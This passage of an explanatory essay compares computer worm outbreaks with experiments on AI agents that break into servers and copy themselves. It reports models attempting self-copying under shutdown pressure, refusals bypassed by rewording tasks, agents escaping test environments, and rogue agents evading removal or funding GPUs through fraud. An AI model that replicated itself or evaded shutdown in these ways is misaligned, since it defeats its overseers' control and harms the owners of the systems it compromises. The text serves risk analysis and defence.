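| Worm | Hosts reached | Share of the relevant pool | Time | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | about 6,000 (a rough guess) | about 10% of the internet | about a day | Administrators disconnected machines and shared repairs |
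| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | under 4% of machines running IIS | 14 hours | Programmed cutoff, close to saturation |
| Slammer, 2003 | at least 75,000 | over 90% of vulnerable machines | 10 minutes | Saturation |
| Conficker, 2008 | several million | roughly 1% of the world's PCs | months | Patches and clean-up, over years |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 200,000 to 300,000 | under 0.1% of Windows machines | mostly one day | An off switch in the worm |
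| NotPetya, 2017 | at least tens of thousands | unknown; most Windows machines in some companies | mostly one day | Few links to further networks |
| Shai-Hulud and variants, 2025–26 | 1 to 868 packages per wave | under 0.1% of packages in the npm registry | hours to days | Removal of infected packages |

The oldest of the fast worms reached the largest share of the internet. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it at six in the evening on 2 November 1988, and the first public warning came about six and a half hours later. The internet then had some 60,000 hosts, many of which ran closely related operating systems. The usual count of 6,000 infected hosts comes from a guess that the worm had infected a tenth of them.

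Conficker spread much more slowly than Slammer but reached many times more machines. It appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited, and it also spread through weak passwords and USB drives. A group of companies and researchers blocked the internet addresses its creators could have used to send it commands. This did not remove the worm, and many machines were still infected years later.

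WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded payment. Before doing so, each copy tried to reach a certain web address and shut down if the address responded. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed the unregistered address in the code and registered it several hours after the outbreak began. New copies then shut down immediately on machines that could reach the address. This probably saved many machines, but a more careful attacker would have left out the check, so there is little reason to expect that the next worm could be stopped the same way.

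The table favours large outbreaks because small ones attract less attention. Moore and colleagues mention that WANK, Ramen and Lion, three worms that appeared between 1989 and early 2001, spread only to a limited extent. Weaver and colleagues write that a worm with a fault in its copying code usually fails to spread. Many attempts probably failed without leaving a record, so the table can't show how often a released worm becomes a major outbreak.

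### Shai-Hulud and its variants

Shai-Hulud spreads through npm, the registry where programmers download packages of JavaScript code. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals passwords and access keys from the developer's machine and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages. Its hosts are developers' machines and accounts, but researchers mostly count infected packages because these are public.

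The number of infected packages has varied widely between waves. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 by 16 September 2025, early in the first wave. In November, according to CyberScoop, attackers put a new version into almost 500 packages over three days, exposing more than 26,000 code repositories on GitHub. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, records further campaigns in April and May 2026 and an attack on at least 32 packages on 1 June. In August, a variant named ChainDrop infected at least 868 packages, according to a count by the security company Aikido cited in TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The figure of 1,300 in the headline refers to package versions.

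Later waves were tiny. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the worm in four package releases in September, and *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports a variant in one version of one package in October. Across all the waves, the worm reached anywhere from one package to several hundred, so outcomes don't seem limited to total or negligible spread. As with the record of past epidemics, though, this range doesn't refute the two-peak theorem, because each wave used different code and met different defences. Some attackers may also have published many of the infected packages themselves.

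Shai-Hulud can't spread like Slammer because it generally has to wait until someone installs an infected package, so its generation time depends on developers and their automated systems. Defenders can also remove infected versions from one central registry. But each copy of the worm can reach an important target. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives an early count of about 400 packages, a tiny fraction of the millions in the registry. The two billion installs are not two billion infections, because automated systems install the same packages repeatedly and most of a month's installs may take place before or after the infected version is available. The figure does show that the worm had reached some of the network's hubs.

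### Monoculture

A worm can infect only machines with the flaw it exploits, so its reach depends more on how many machines share that flaw than on how fast it spreads. This is the basis of the monoculture argument, which takes its name from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer and six other security specialists applied the argument to Microsoft. Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, so a flaw in Windows left nearly all of them open to an attack that could spread from one machine to the next. The group suggested that no operating system should run more than half of the machines in government or in any critical industry.

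Reid (2003) made the same case that year for smaller systems in *A Survey of ccTLD DNS Vulnerabilities*, which advised the organisations that run national internet domains to avoid any single point of failure. Their name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, should not all depend on one type of hardware or on a single program, network, site or organisation. Weaver and colleagues write that monocultures form anyway because identical machines are easier to manage, staff learn the same skills, and vendors behave monopolistically.

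Against a worm that guesses addresses, software diversity reduces both the number of vulnerable machines and the share of them that the worm infects. Suppose all machines run one product, a worm that exploits a flaw in it has an R0 of 5, and owners remove copies and fix the flaw at a steady rate. The worm would infect 99% of machines, according to the final-size equation. If the machines were split evenly between two products with no flaws in common, half as many of the worm's attempts would succeed. Its R0 would be 2.5, and it would infect 89% of one half, or about 45% of all machines. With five equally common products, R0 would be 1 and a major outbreak would be impossible.

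The second benefit disappears if the worm spreads so fast that nobody removes copies during the outbreak. R0 is then very large whether there are two products or five, and the worm saturates whichever group it can infect. Diversity still ensures that the other groups survive, which is what matters for a service that can keep running on the remaining machines.

The argument has several limits:

- **Market share overstates the pool.** Code Red infected fewer than one in 25 machines with the software it attacked. Versions, settings, patches and firewalls already divide the users of one product into groups with different weaknesses.
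- **A worm can carry several attacks.** The Morris worm infected two makes of computer. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, used at least five ways of spreading and got behind many firewalls. A worm with an attack for each product treats a diverse population as a single pool, and one that an AI model directs might devise such attacks as it goes.
- **Rare software is not safe from a fast worm.** Before Slammer, a product on 20,000 machines seemed too rare for a worm that guesses addresses. The Slammer team estimated that a similar worm could infect all 20,000 in under an hour. In March 2004, the Witty worm infected about 12,000 machines running certain security products and gradually destroyed the data on their disks.
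- **Different products share parts.** Two programs from rival companies may contain the same free library of code, and a flaw in that library makes both vulnerable.

An organisation that adopts diverse software also has to learn and patch more products, and an intruder who needs only one way in has more products to attack. A company with two operating systems is less likely to lose everything at once but may be more likely to suffer some break-in. Geer and his co-authors were mainly concerned with the risk of losing everything at once, which is the relevant risk for a claim about total harm.

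### Infection and harm

The argument is about the number of infected hosts, but people care about damage, which can be much greater or much smaller than that number suggests. Slammer carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and trouble with the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the disruption came from the worm's traffic, which filled connections and crashed network equipment, so it affected many machines that Slammer could not infect. Code Red likewise crashed some printers, modems and routers by sending them a message meant for a web server.

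Slammer could have done far more harm without infecting more machines. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped scanning after ten minutes and stayed dormant on the 75,000 machines it had infected. Defenders would have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Low damage in the first days of an outbreak is therefore weak evidence that the damage will stay low.

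Conficker and NotPetya show that the number of infections is a poor measure of harm. Conficker's operators controlled millions of machines but used them for little more than spam and fake security software. NotPetya reached far fewer machines, but the White House estimated that it caused more than $10 billion in damage. It started on 27 June 2017 from a tampered update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, then spread within their networks and made machines unusable. It entered multinational companies through their local offices. One was the shipping firm Maersk, which had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Maersk recovered its central directory of users and machines only because a power cut had disconnected a copy in Ghana before the attack. NotPetya disabled nearly all the computers inside such a company, although most of the world's computers were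 unaffected.

A worm can also make the response harmful. In 2003, Weaver and colleagues described a possible worm that does no damage unless someone disturbs it. The October 2026 variant of Shai-Hulud works this way. According to Cross, it monitors the GitHub access keys it has stolen and deletes the user's home directory if someone cancels them. Cancelling stolen keys is normally the first step of a clean-up, so defenders who follow the usual procedure trigger the deletion, however quickly they respond.

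Widespread failure does not require replication either. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows machines, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, more than a hundred times Slammer's recorded total. A central service sent the same file to every machine that was online, so the file did not need to copy itself. The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they were concentrated in large organisations. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to important systems.

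CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could receive the correction. Technicians had to repair many of these by hand, sometimes using a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk, and the work took days.

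## AI agents that copy themselves

A worm that uses an AI model to choose its attacks can infect more kinds of machine than the worms from Morris to NotPetya could. This could make premise 2 more plausible, but the worm also needs hosts that can run the model, which could make the premise less plausible. Researchers measured parts of both effects in 2026.

### A worm that adapts to each host

The prototype AI worm from Nicolas Papernot's team runs on an open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download and use without the developer's permission. The model fits on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe releasing the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices and ran many versions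 of Linux and Windows. The worm started with no information about the network or its weaknesses. The team ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting a single copy and leaving it alone for seven days.

On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts (70%) and started working copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the first share as 73.8%, apparently because it divides by the 31.3 weaknesses instead of the 33 hosts. The worm reached half the network in about five days.

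These results weaken the case for software diversity as a defence. In the earlier monoculture example, splitting machines evenly among five products with no common flaws cut a worm's R0 from 5 to 1 and prevented a major outbreak. An adaptive worm that makes as many contacts but can infect 62% of the machines running each product would have an R0 of 3.1. By the final-size equation, it would infect about 95% of the vulnerable machines, or 59% of all machines. Adding more products would not help, because the worm can spread between machines running different ones.

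Patching is also less effective, because the worm can fall back on other weaknesses, such as reused passwords. It can also exploit flaws disclosed after its model was trained. Guan and colleagues included three hosts with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, and the worm used public advisories to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them.

Differences between machines still slow the worm. It makes hundreds of calls to its model for each target, whereas Slammer sent every target the same short message. Between 34% and 72% of the worm's attempts to gain control succeeded, depending on the category of weakness. Some machines are also harder to infect than others, so extrapolating from the worm's early progress would overestimate its eventual reach.

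The 62% is not a forecast for a real company, because every machine in the test had at least one exploitable weakness and none ran active defences. If only a fifth of a company's machines had a weakness the worm could use, infecting 62% of those would compromise about 12% of all its machines. The worm would also lose time on the other four-fifths. Every machine in the test could also contact every other. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic segmentation, which divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them, would greatly limit the worm's reach.

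In other respects, the test may understate what an attacker could do. The team gave the worm no means of hiding and used a model well behind the best available. But the team also gave it purpose-built tools for installing new copies, and with them the worm copied itself to 88% of the hosts it controlled. Without these tools, the model often made errors when installing copies.

### Copying a whole model

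In the main runs of that experiment, the copies used a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated network for their reasoning, so they did not have to set up a model on each host. Guan and colleagues tested setting up a model separately, on machines with GPUs, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, made this step part of every run in the experiments behind *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a server, transfer a model together with the software that lets it act as an agent, and start the model there. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered requests. The models in this table all attacked the same server:

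| Model running the attack | Model it installed | Gained full control | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 58% | 33% |

The Qwen models are open-weight, and the number after the hyphen is their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that make up a model. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.6-27B refused 11 of its 59 runs; counting those refusals, 27% of its runs produced a working copy. Leaving out refusals makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, since the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

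For several models, installing the copy was harder than breaking in. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Almost all of the improvement in its successors was in installing the copy, so a test of hacking alone would have missed the rise in the success rate from 6% to 81% in nine months.

The 81% for Opus 4.6 is how often it installed a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, because Opus has no access to its own weights (its parameters). If those copies had to spread unaided, the second generation would depend on Qwen3.5-122B's ability, and that model succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. Qwen3.6-27B had a lower success rate than Opus, 33%, but it copied itself, so each new copy can attempt the same task.

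The Palisade researchers tested whether copies could make further copies, using four servers they had placed with cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first server and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to the second server, that copy made another on the third, and that one made another on the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

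One completed chain shows that such copying is possible but gives little idea of how often it works. Separate tests of Qwen3.5-122B started the later hops from servers that earlier copies had set up. The success rate was 19% on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, a chain with a single attempt at each hop would complete all three about once in 1,000 tries. The targets differed from hop to hop, so the falling rates do not prove that the copies were getting worse.

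The targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single, fairly simple flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally add. The agents also had the address of each target. On the open internet, they would have to find servers that were reachable and vulnerable and had suitable GPUs. The researchers did not test such a search on a large scale, and they think it is probably the main obstacle to spread outside the laboratory.

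### From success rates to R

A 33% success rate does not mean that R is 0.33. If a copy attacks m suitable, uninfected hosts on average before someone removes it, and each attack produces a working copy with probability p, then

R = m × p.

At a success rate of 33%, R exceeds one if each copy attacks more than three suitable hosts on average. At 6%, each copy needs to attack about 16.

A copy that survives for ten days and can start a new attack every 54 minutes has time for about 267 attacks. If it never ran short of suitable hosts, R would be about 17 at a success rate of 6% and about 89 at 33%. If it found only two suitable hosts in those ten days, R would be 0.13 or 0.67 at those success rates, and the replicator would die out. The supply of hosts therefore matters more here than whether the success rate is 6% or 33%. Removing copies quickly has the same effect as a shortage of hosts,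 because a copy that lasts two hours can complete only two attacks.

Copies can also attack a host again after a failure. In the Guan experiment, 44% of attempts to take control succeeded, but the worm ended up controlling 70% of hosts. That works out to about 52 attempts per run, or 1.6 per host. Different copies tried different approaches, so a host that resisted one copy could still fall to the next. The copies also shared passwords they had found, so the success rate may have depended on the number of copies, as it does for cooperating agents.

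In any outbreak that has ended, including Slammer's, the average number of new copies made by each copy is below one, because every copy except the first has exactly one parent. The average run in the experiment ended with 20.4 new copies in addition to the first, or about 0.95 per copy, but this does not mean that R0 was below one. Nobody removed copies during the experiment, and only the supply of hosts could keep R from growing with time.

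R might also rise from one generation to the next if copies pass on what they have learned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that Anthropic tested this with small models that had to get a copy running on an unfamiliar device. When models left notes for the copies that followed, their success rate rose from 45% to a peak of 84%. With two suitable hosts per copy and no other obstacles, that would raise R from 0.9 to about 1.7. A standard branching process, which assumes that copying probabilities never change, would keep R at 0.9 and wrongly predict certain extinction.

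Changes to the model itself could have a similar effect. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, shows that small language models can evolve when they copy their own weights with random changes and only the better ones survive. Selection also favoured lower mutation rates, and a language model can reduce its rate to zero, which may stop its evolution. A large model could in principle reproduce by training a new model on its own output, but Hintze judges this technically and economically infeasible for now.

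### Slower than Slammer, faster than most companies

AI replicators have been much slower than the fastest worms:

| Replicator | Pace | Multiple of Slammer's doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | doubled every 8.5 seconds | 1 |
| Code Red, 2001 | doubled every 37 minutes | about 260 |
| Palisade's chain, 2026 | 54 minutes per hop | about 380 |
| Guan and colleagues' worm, 2026 | five days to reach half of 33 hosts | about 13,000 |

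The last figure is based on about four doublings of 30 hours each over the five days. The number of copies actually rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off. Guan and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the small network and the difficulty of the remaining hosts. The straight line is harder to explain. Growth may have been held back because new copies on ordinary machines added no reasoning capacity, but a network of 33 hosts also has room for only five doublings. This curve is a poor basis for extrapolating to millions of machines.

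Palisade's 54 minutes is a generation time, and the doubling time would usually be longer. If every copy attacked a new host every 54 minutes and a third of attacks succeeded, the population would grow by a third each round and double in a little over two hours. At a success rate of 81% it would double in 63 minutes, and at 6% it would take ten hours. These figures assume that copies never run out of hosts and that failed attacks take no longer than successful ones.

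Even ten hours is short compared with the time companies take to notice an intruder. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of ten days, from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. In that time, a replicator that doubled every ten hours would double 24 times and grow from one copy to more than 16 million, if there were that many hosts. The adaptive worm reached half of its network in five days, so it would also have spread widely before a response that took ten days.

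Mandiant's median is only a rough comparison because it covers all kinds of intrusion, including those by people who take care to hide. The Guan team's worm left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for, and a company might notice it within hours. But one company's discovery helps the others only if it leads to a warning they can act on. Automatic defences too slow for Slammer would have hundreds of times longer to work against a replicator spreading at Palisade's pace. For AI worms, premise 3 therefore depends much more on how well defenders have prepared than it did for Slammer. The pace will probably increase as models need less time to reason about each target.

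### Tests of the separate skills

Before these experiments, researchers mostly tested the skills involved in self-replication one at a time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The tasks test whether an AI can obtain resources, get hold of a model's weights, set up copies on other computers, and keep those copies running for long periods. In 2025, the team found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded on many parts of it and were improving quickly.

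Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. This standard is lenient, because a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would meet it if attempts are independent.

UK AISI states that RepliBench tests the components of replication, not the whole process, so its scores are hard to convert into the chance that a model copies itself. A model that succeeds at each of four necessary steps 60% of the time completes all four only 13% of the time, if the steps are independent and it gets one try at each. According to the Palisade paper, models' success rate in the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. That is a steep rise, but the rate of complete copying could be much lower than 60%.

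None of these tests shows that an AI would copy itself without instructions. The institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. The Palisade paper cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which an automatic process repeatedly shuts down parts of the service that the agent maintains. Copying would be a fairly ordinary way to keep the service running in both settings, so an attempt does not necessarily mean the model wants to survive.

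AI agents have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, most prominently in the July 2026 incident. But *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical in October. The model's own inclinations matter much less for an AI worm that a person releases deliberately.

### Hardware as the limiting host

The Slammer worm was 404 bytes long and could run on any machine it infected. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer, and the model needs two H100s, which are high-end data-centre GPUs. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU. Few servers on the internet have such chips. An AI replicator that carries its own model can therefore have very few susceptible hosts, even if it can break into nearly any machine.

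Guan and colleagues partly avoided this limit by having copies on ordinary machines send their reasoning to infected machines with GPUs. Such a worm can reach cheap devices but still needs new GPUs to keep growing exponentially. Suppose that the reasoning capacity of one GPU is enough to infect c new hosts a day, and that a share g of those hosts have a suitable GPU. If nobody removes copies, the number of infected GPUs doubles every

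0.693 / (c × g) days.

In the test network, 5 of the 33 hosts counted as GPU machines, so g was about 15%. If c is 1, the number of infected GPUs doubles every 4.6 days. If only one host in a hundred has a suitable GPU, doubling takes 69 days. If defenders also remove each infected GPU after ten days on average, R for GPUs is 10 × c × g, which is about 1.5 when g is 15% and 0.1 when g is 1%. The worm could shorten the doubling time and raise R by seeking out machines with GPUs, but this would take extra searching.

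This dependence makes the machines with GPUs an obvious target for defenders. If defenders disconnected all of them, the copies on cameras and laptops could not reason unless they could reach a GPU in another network. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the infected hosts would not neutralise the worm, because the rest would carry on, but that claim is too strong for a network in which few machines have GPUs.

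Smaller models would enlarge the pool of possible hosts. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of whether an AI could run without any GPUs. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model among them, since no single box had enough memory. The model ran, but it produced less than half a token (a word or part of a word) per second. In this arrangement, one host is a group of 15 devices, and the replicator has to capture all 15 to make one more copy.

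In a second experiment, Zhou and Freeman placed an AI worm on one of eight simulated devices and instructed it to spread to the others. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

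Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had started the worm and that they had left the target devices without passwords. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and that small models had still failed. His criticism is fair about breaking in, because the test deliberately made that step easy. The Palisade and Guan experiments are better evidence on breaking in, though their targets were also weak. The Anthropic test is mainly about the next step, getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of device.

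Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would spread from one device to two million in about nine weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, mentions that a botnet called Kimwolf has already infected over two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes, so a pool of that size is realistic. All of them together would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s. A replicator that captured a thousand H100s in data centres would have 25 times as much, so the number of infected hosts is a poor guide to what an AI replicator could do.

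The size of the files also makes the spread easier to notice. Home devices don't normally send each other many gigabytes, so internet providers could detect such transfers and quarantine those customers. Detection would be harder in data centres, where companies move large models every day. In the Palisade experiments, agents also chose different ways to transfer the files, so a filter for one method would have missed some copies.

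### How large a rogue population could become

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found no decisive barrier to a very large population of AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR later gave this threat a lower priority. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes similar changes at the large AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2024 version made it only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a model's release. These decisions reflect how the organisations ranked the threat against others and are not evidence that anyone had found a barrier.

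Hardware may not be a decisive barrier, because agents might not need to steal it. An A100 GPU costs one or two dollars an hour to rent, or $24 to $48 a day. An agent that reliably earned more than that, honestly or through fraud, could pay for its own GPU and save towards renting another for a copy of itself. The number of agents could then grow without any break-ins until they ran out of profitable work or rental companies turned them away.

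Some cybersecurity experts doubt that powerful models could spread like this. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, they argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would attract attention. One of them, Watkins, thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself for now because it needs so many resources. According to Nolan, some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, a model that size would take up 5 terabytes, about 42 times as much as Qwen3.5-122B, and need a data centre to run.

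The two sides are partly talking about different replicators. The sceptics' case is strong for the largest models, because few places can run them and the owners of that hardware would probably notice losing so much expensive capacity. The case is weaker for small models, and it weakens further as they improve. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, but Qwen3.6-35B, its successor of the same size, did so in 13% of runs. Improvements like this turn existing machines into susceptible hosts.

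Countermeasures could keep a population small without eliminating it. Suppose 50,000 GPU servers are susceptible, and their owners delete any copy they find but do not fix the weakness that let it in. In the SIS model, the population settles at about 25,000 copies if R0 is 2 and about 4,500 if it is 1.1. It dies out if R0 is 0.9. If owners also fix the weakness, each fix leaves fewer susceptible servers, and the outbreak eventually ends unless new vulnerable servers appear or the agents find other ways in. This calculation excludes agents that rent their computers, and stopping those depends on whether rental companies and banks can tell them apart from paying customers.

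## AI that improves AI as a chain reaction

An AI that never copied itself onto anyone else's computer could still cause runaway growth if it helped its developer build a better AI, which then helped build one better still. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Capability multiplies as one improvement leads to others, just as one infection causes others. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at all intellectual work, since designing machines is part of that work. By the logic of premise 1, it follows only if each improvement leads to enough further ones.

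### Fermi's reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of self-improving AI, illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) retells how Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite, in a court under a Chicago sports stadium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The pile's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission, so it corresponds to R.

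On 2 December 1942, the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps. After each of the early steps, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the last, it kept rising, as Fermi had predicted, and doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. By then it had doubled 14 times, growing by a factor of about 16,000. The multiplication factor was only 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the radiation would have levelled off again. The pile behaved very differently with 57 layers of material than it would have with 56.

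Some uranium atoms split spontaneously, so the pile had a steady supply of new neutrons even before it reached the threshold. Below the threshold, every chain that these neutrons start dies out, but at a factor of 0.9994 the chains still multiply the supply by about 1,700. Strong amplification therefore does not prove that a reaction can sustain itself. Likewise, AI could greatly multiply the improvements that human researchers make without being able to keep progress going alone.

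Growth above the threshold can also be slow enough to control, as it was in the reactor. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed because they came from the decay of fission products. Without them, the multiplication factor was 0.9946, below the threshold of 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. At a factor of 1.0006, one doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Since the reaction doubled every two minutes, a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average, almost all of it due to the delayed neutrons.

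Yudkowsky writes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. That may be too fast, because a neutron in a graphite pile typically takes about a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, which gives a doubling time of about one second. Either speed would have left very little time to move a rod by hand.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, stresses how narrow the pile's safety margin was. If the factor had been another 0.65% higher, the reaction would no longer have needed delayed neutrons. The pile had few formal safety measures, and Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the physics. Nobody understands AI nearly as well as he understood neutrons, and an unknown effect could have surprised even him. In the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954,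 a form of lithium that the designers had thought inert took part in the reaction, and the yield was three times what they expected.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he was not arguing by analogy, and he had pointed out a major difference in 2008. Neutrons split atoms in the same way over and over, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. AI could also be harder to stop than a reactor, because a capable AI might find its way around an obstacle, whereas uranium does not push the control rod back out. A reader of the 2008 post objected that Fermi had a well-founded model that predicted which layer would matter, but Yudkowsky offered none for AI. The reactor proves that a very regular process can have a sharp threshold, but it doesn't settle whether AI research has one.

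### Growth equations

Economists often represent the feedback with the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r,

where A is the AI's capability and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, AI gives no help and progress is steady. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, and growth is exponential.

With k = 1 and A starting at 1, the solution is e^t when r is 1, and otherwise

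A(t) = (1 + (1 − r) × t)^(1/(1 − r)).

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. The first takes 0.65 units of time, and the infinite series of doublings takes 5 units in total, so A exceeds every finite number before time 5, where its graph has a vertical asymptote. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, but A still grows without limit.

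Capability with r below one keeps growing, though more slowly than an exponential, whereas an outbreak with R below one dies out. At time 1 the three cases are still within about 23% of one another, so early measurements would hardly distinguish them.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes in 2013. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns diminish so steeply that reinvesting them achieves almost nothing. For example, if the gain is the logarithm of the work done, a million units of work yield about 13.8, and adding that to the original work raises the next result by only about 0.00001. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up an economy that still grows exponentially, with doubling times of perhaps a month to a year, and people have some chance to react. In an "intelligence explosion", AI improves itself much faster than people ever could improve it.

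Over any limited period, the equation allows a continuous range of outcomes, unlike outbreak sizes, which have two separate peaks. At time 4, capability is 29 if r is 0.9, 55 if r is 1 (the exponential case), and 165 if r is 1.1. Economists regard r = 1 as a "knife-edge" that a real process is unlikely to hit exactly, but this is a reason to expect the middle case to be rare only in the distant future.

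### Ord's result on generation time

In this equation, every improvement speeds up the next one immediately. In practice, a better AI first has to design, train and test its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

Suppose each generation takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five generations, about 3.3 million. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity by the end of the first generation. The stepwise version eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

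Ord's theorem covers loops whose length changes. There is a vertical asymptote if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited period.
2. The gains from all the generations add up to infinity.

Generation times of 1, ½, ¼ and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 2. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their sum grows without limit. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If generation times halve, a gain of one point of capability per generation is enough for an asymptote, but if the generation time is fixed, no gain is large enough.

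In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if computing speed doubled every two years and the researchers responsible became programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. This can't happen if any step, such as making a new chip, needs a minimum amount of time. Ord considers it very unlikely that any developer can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

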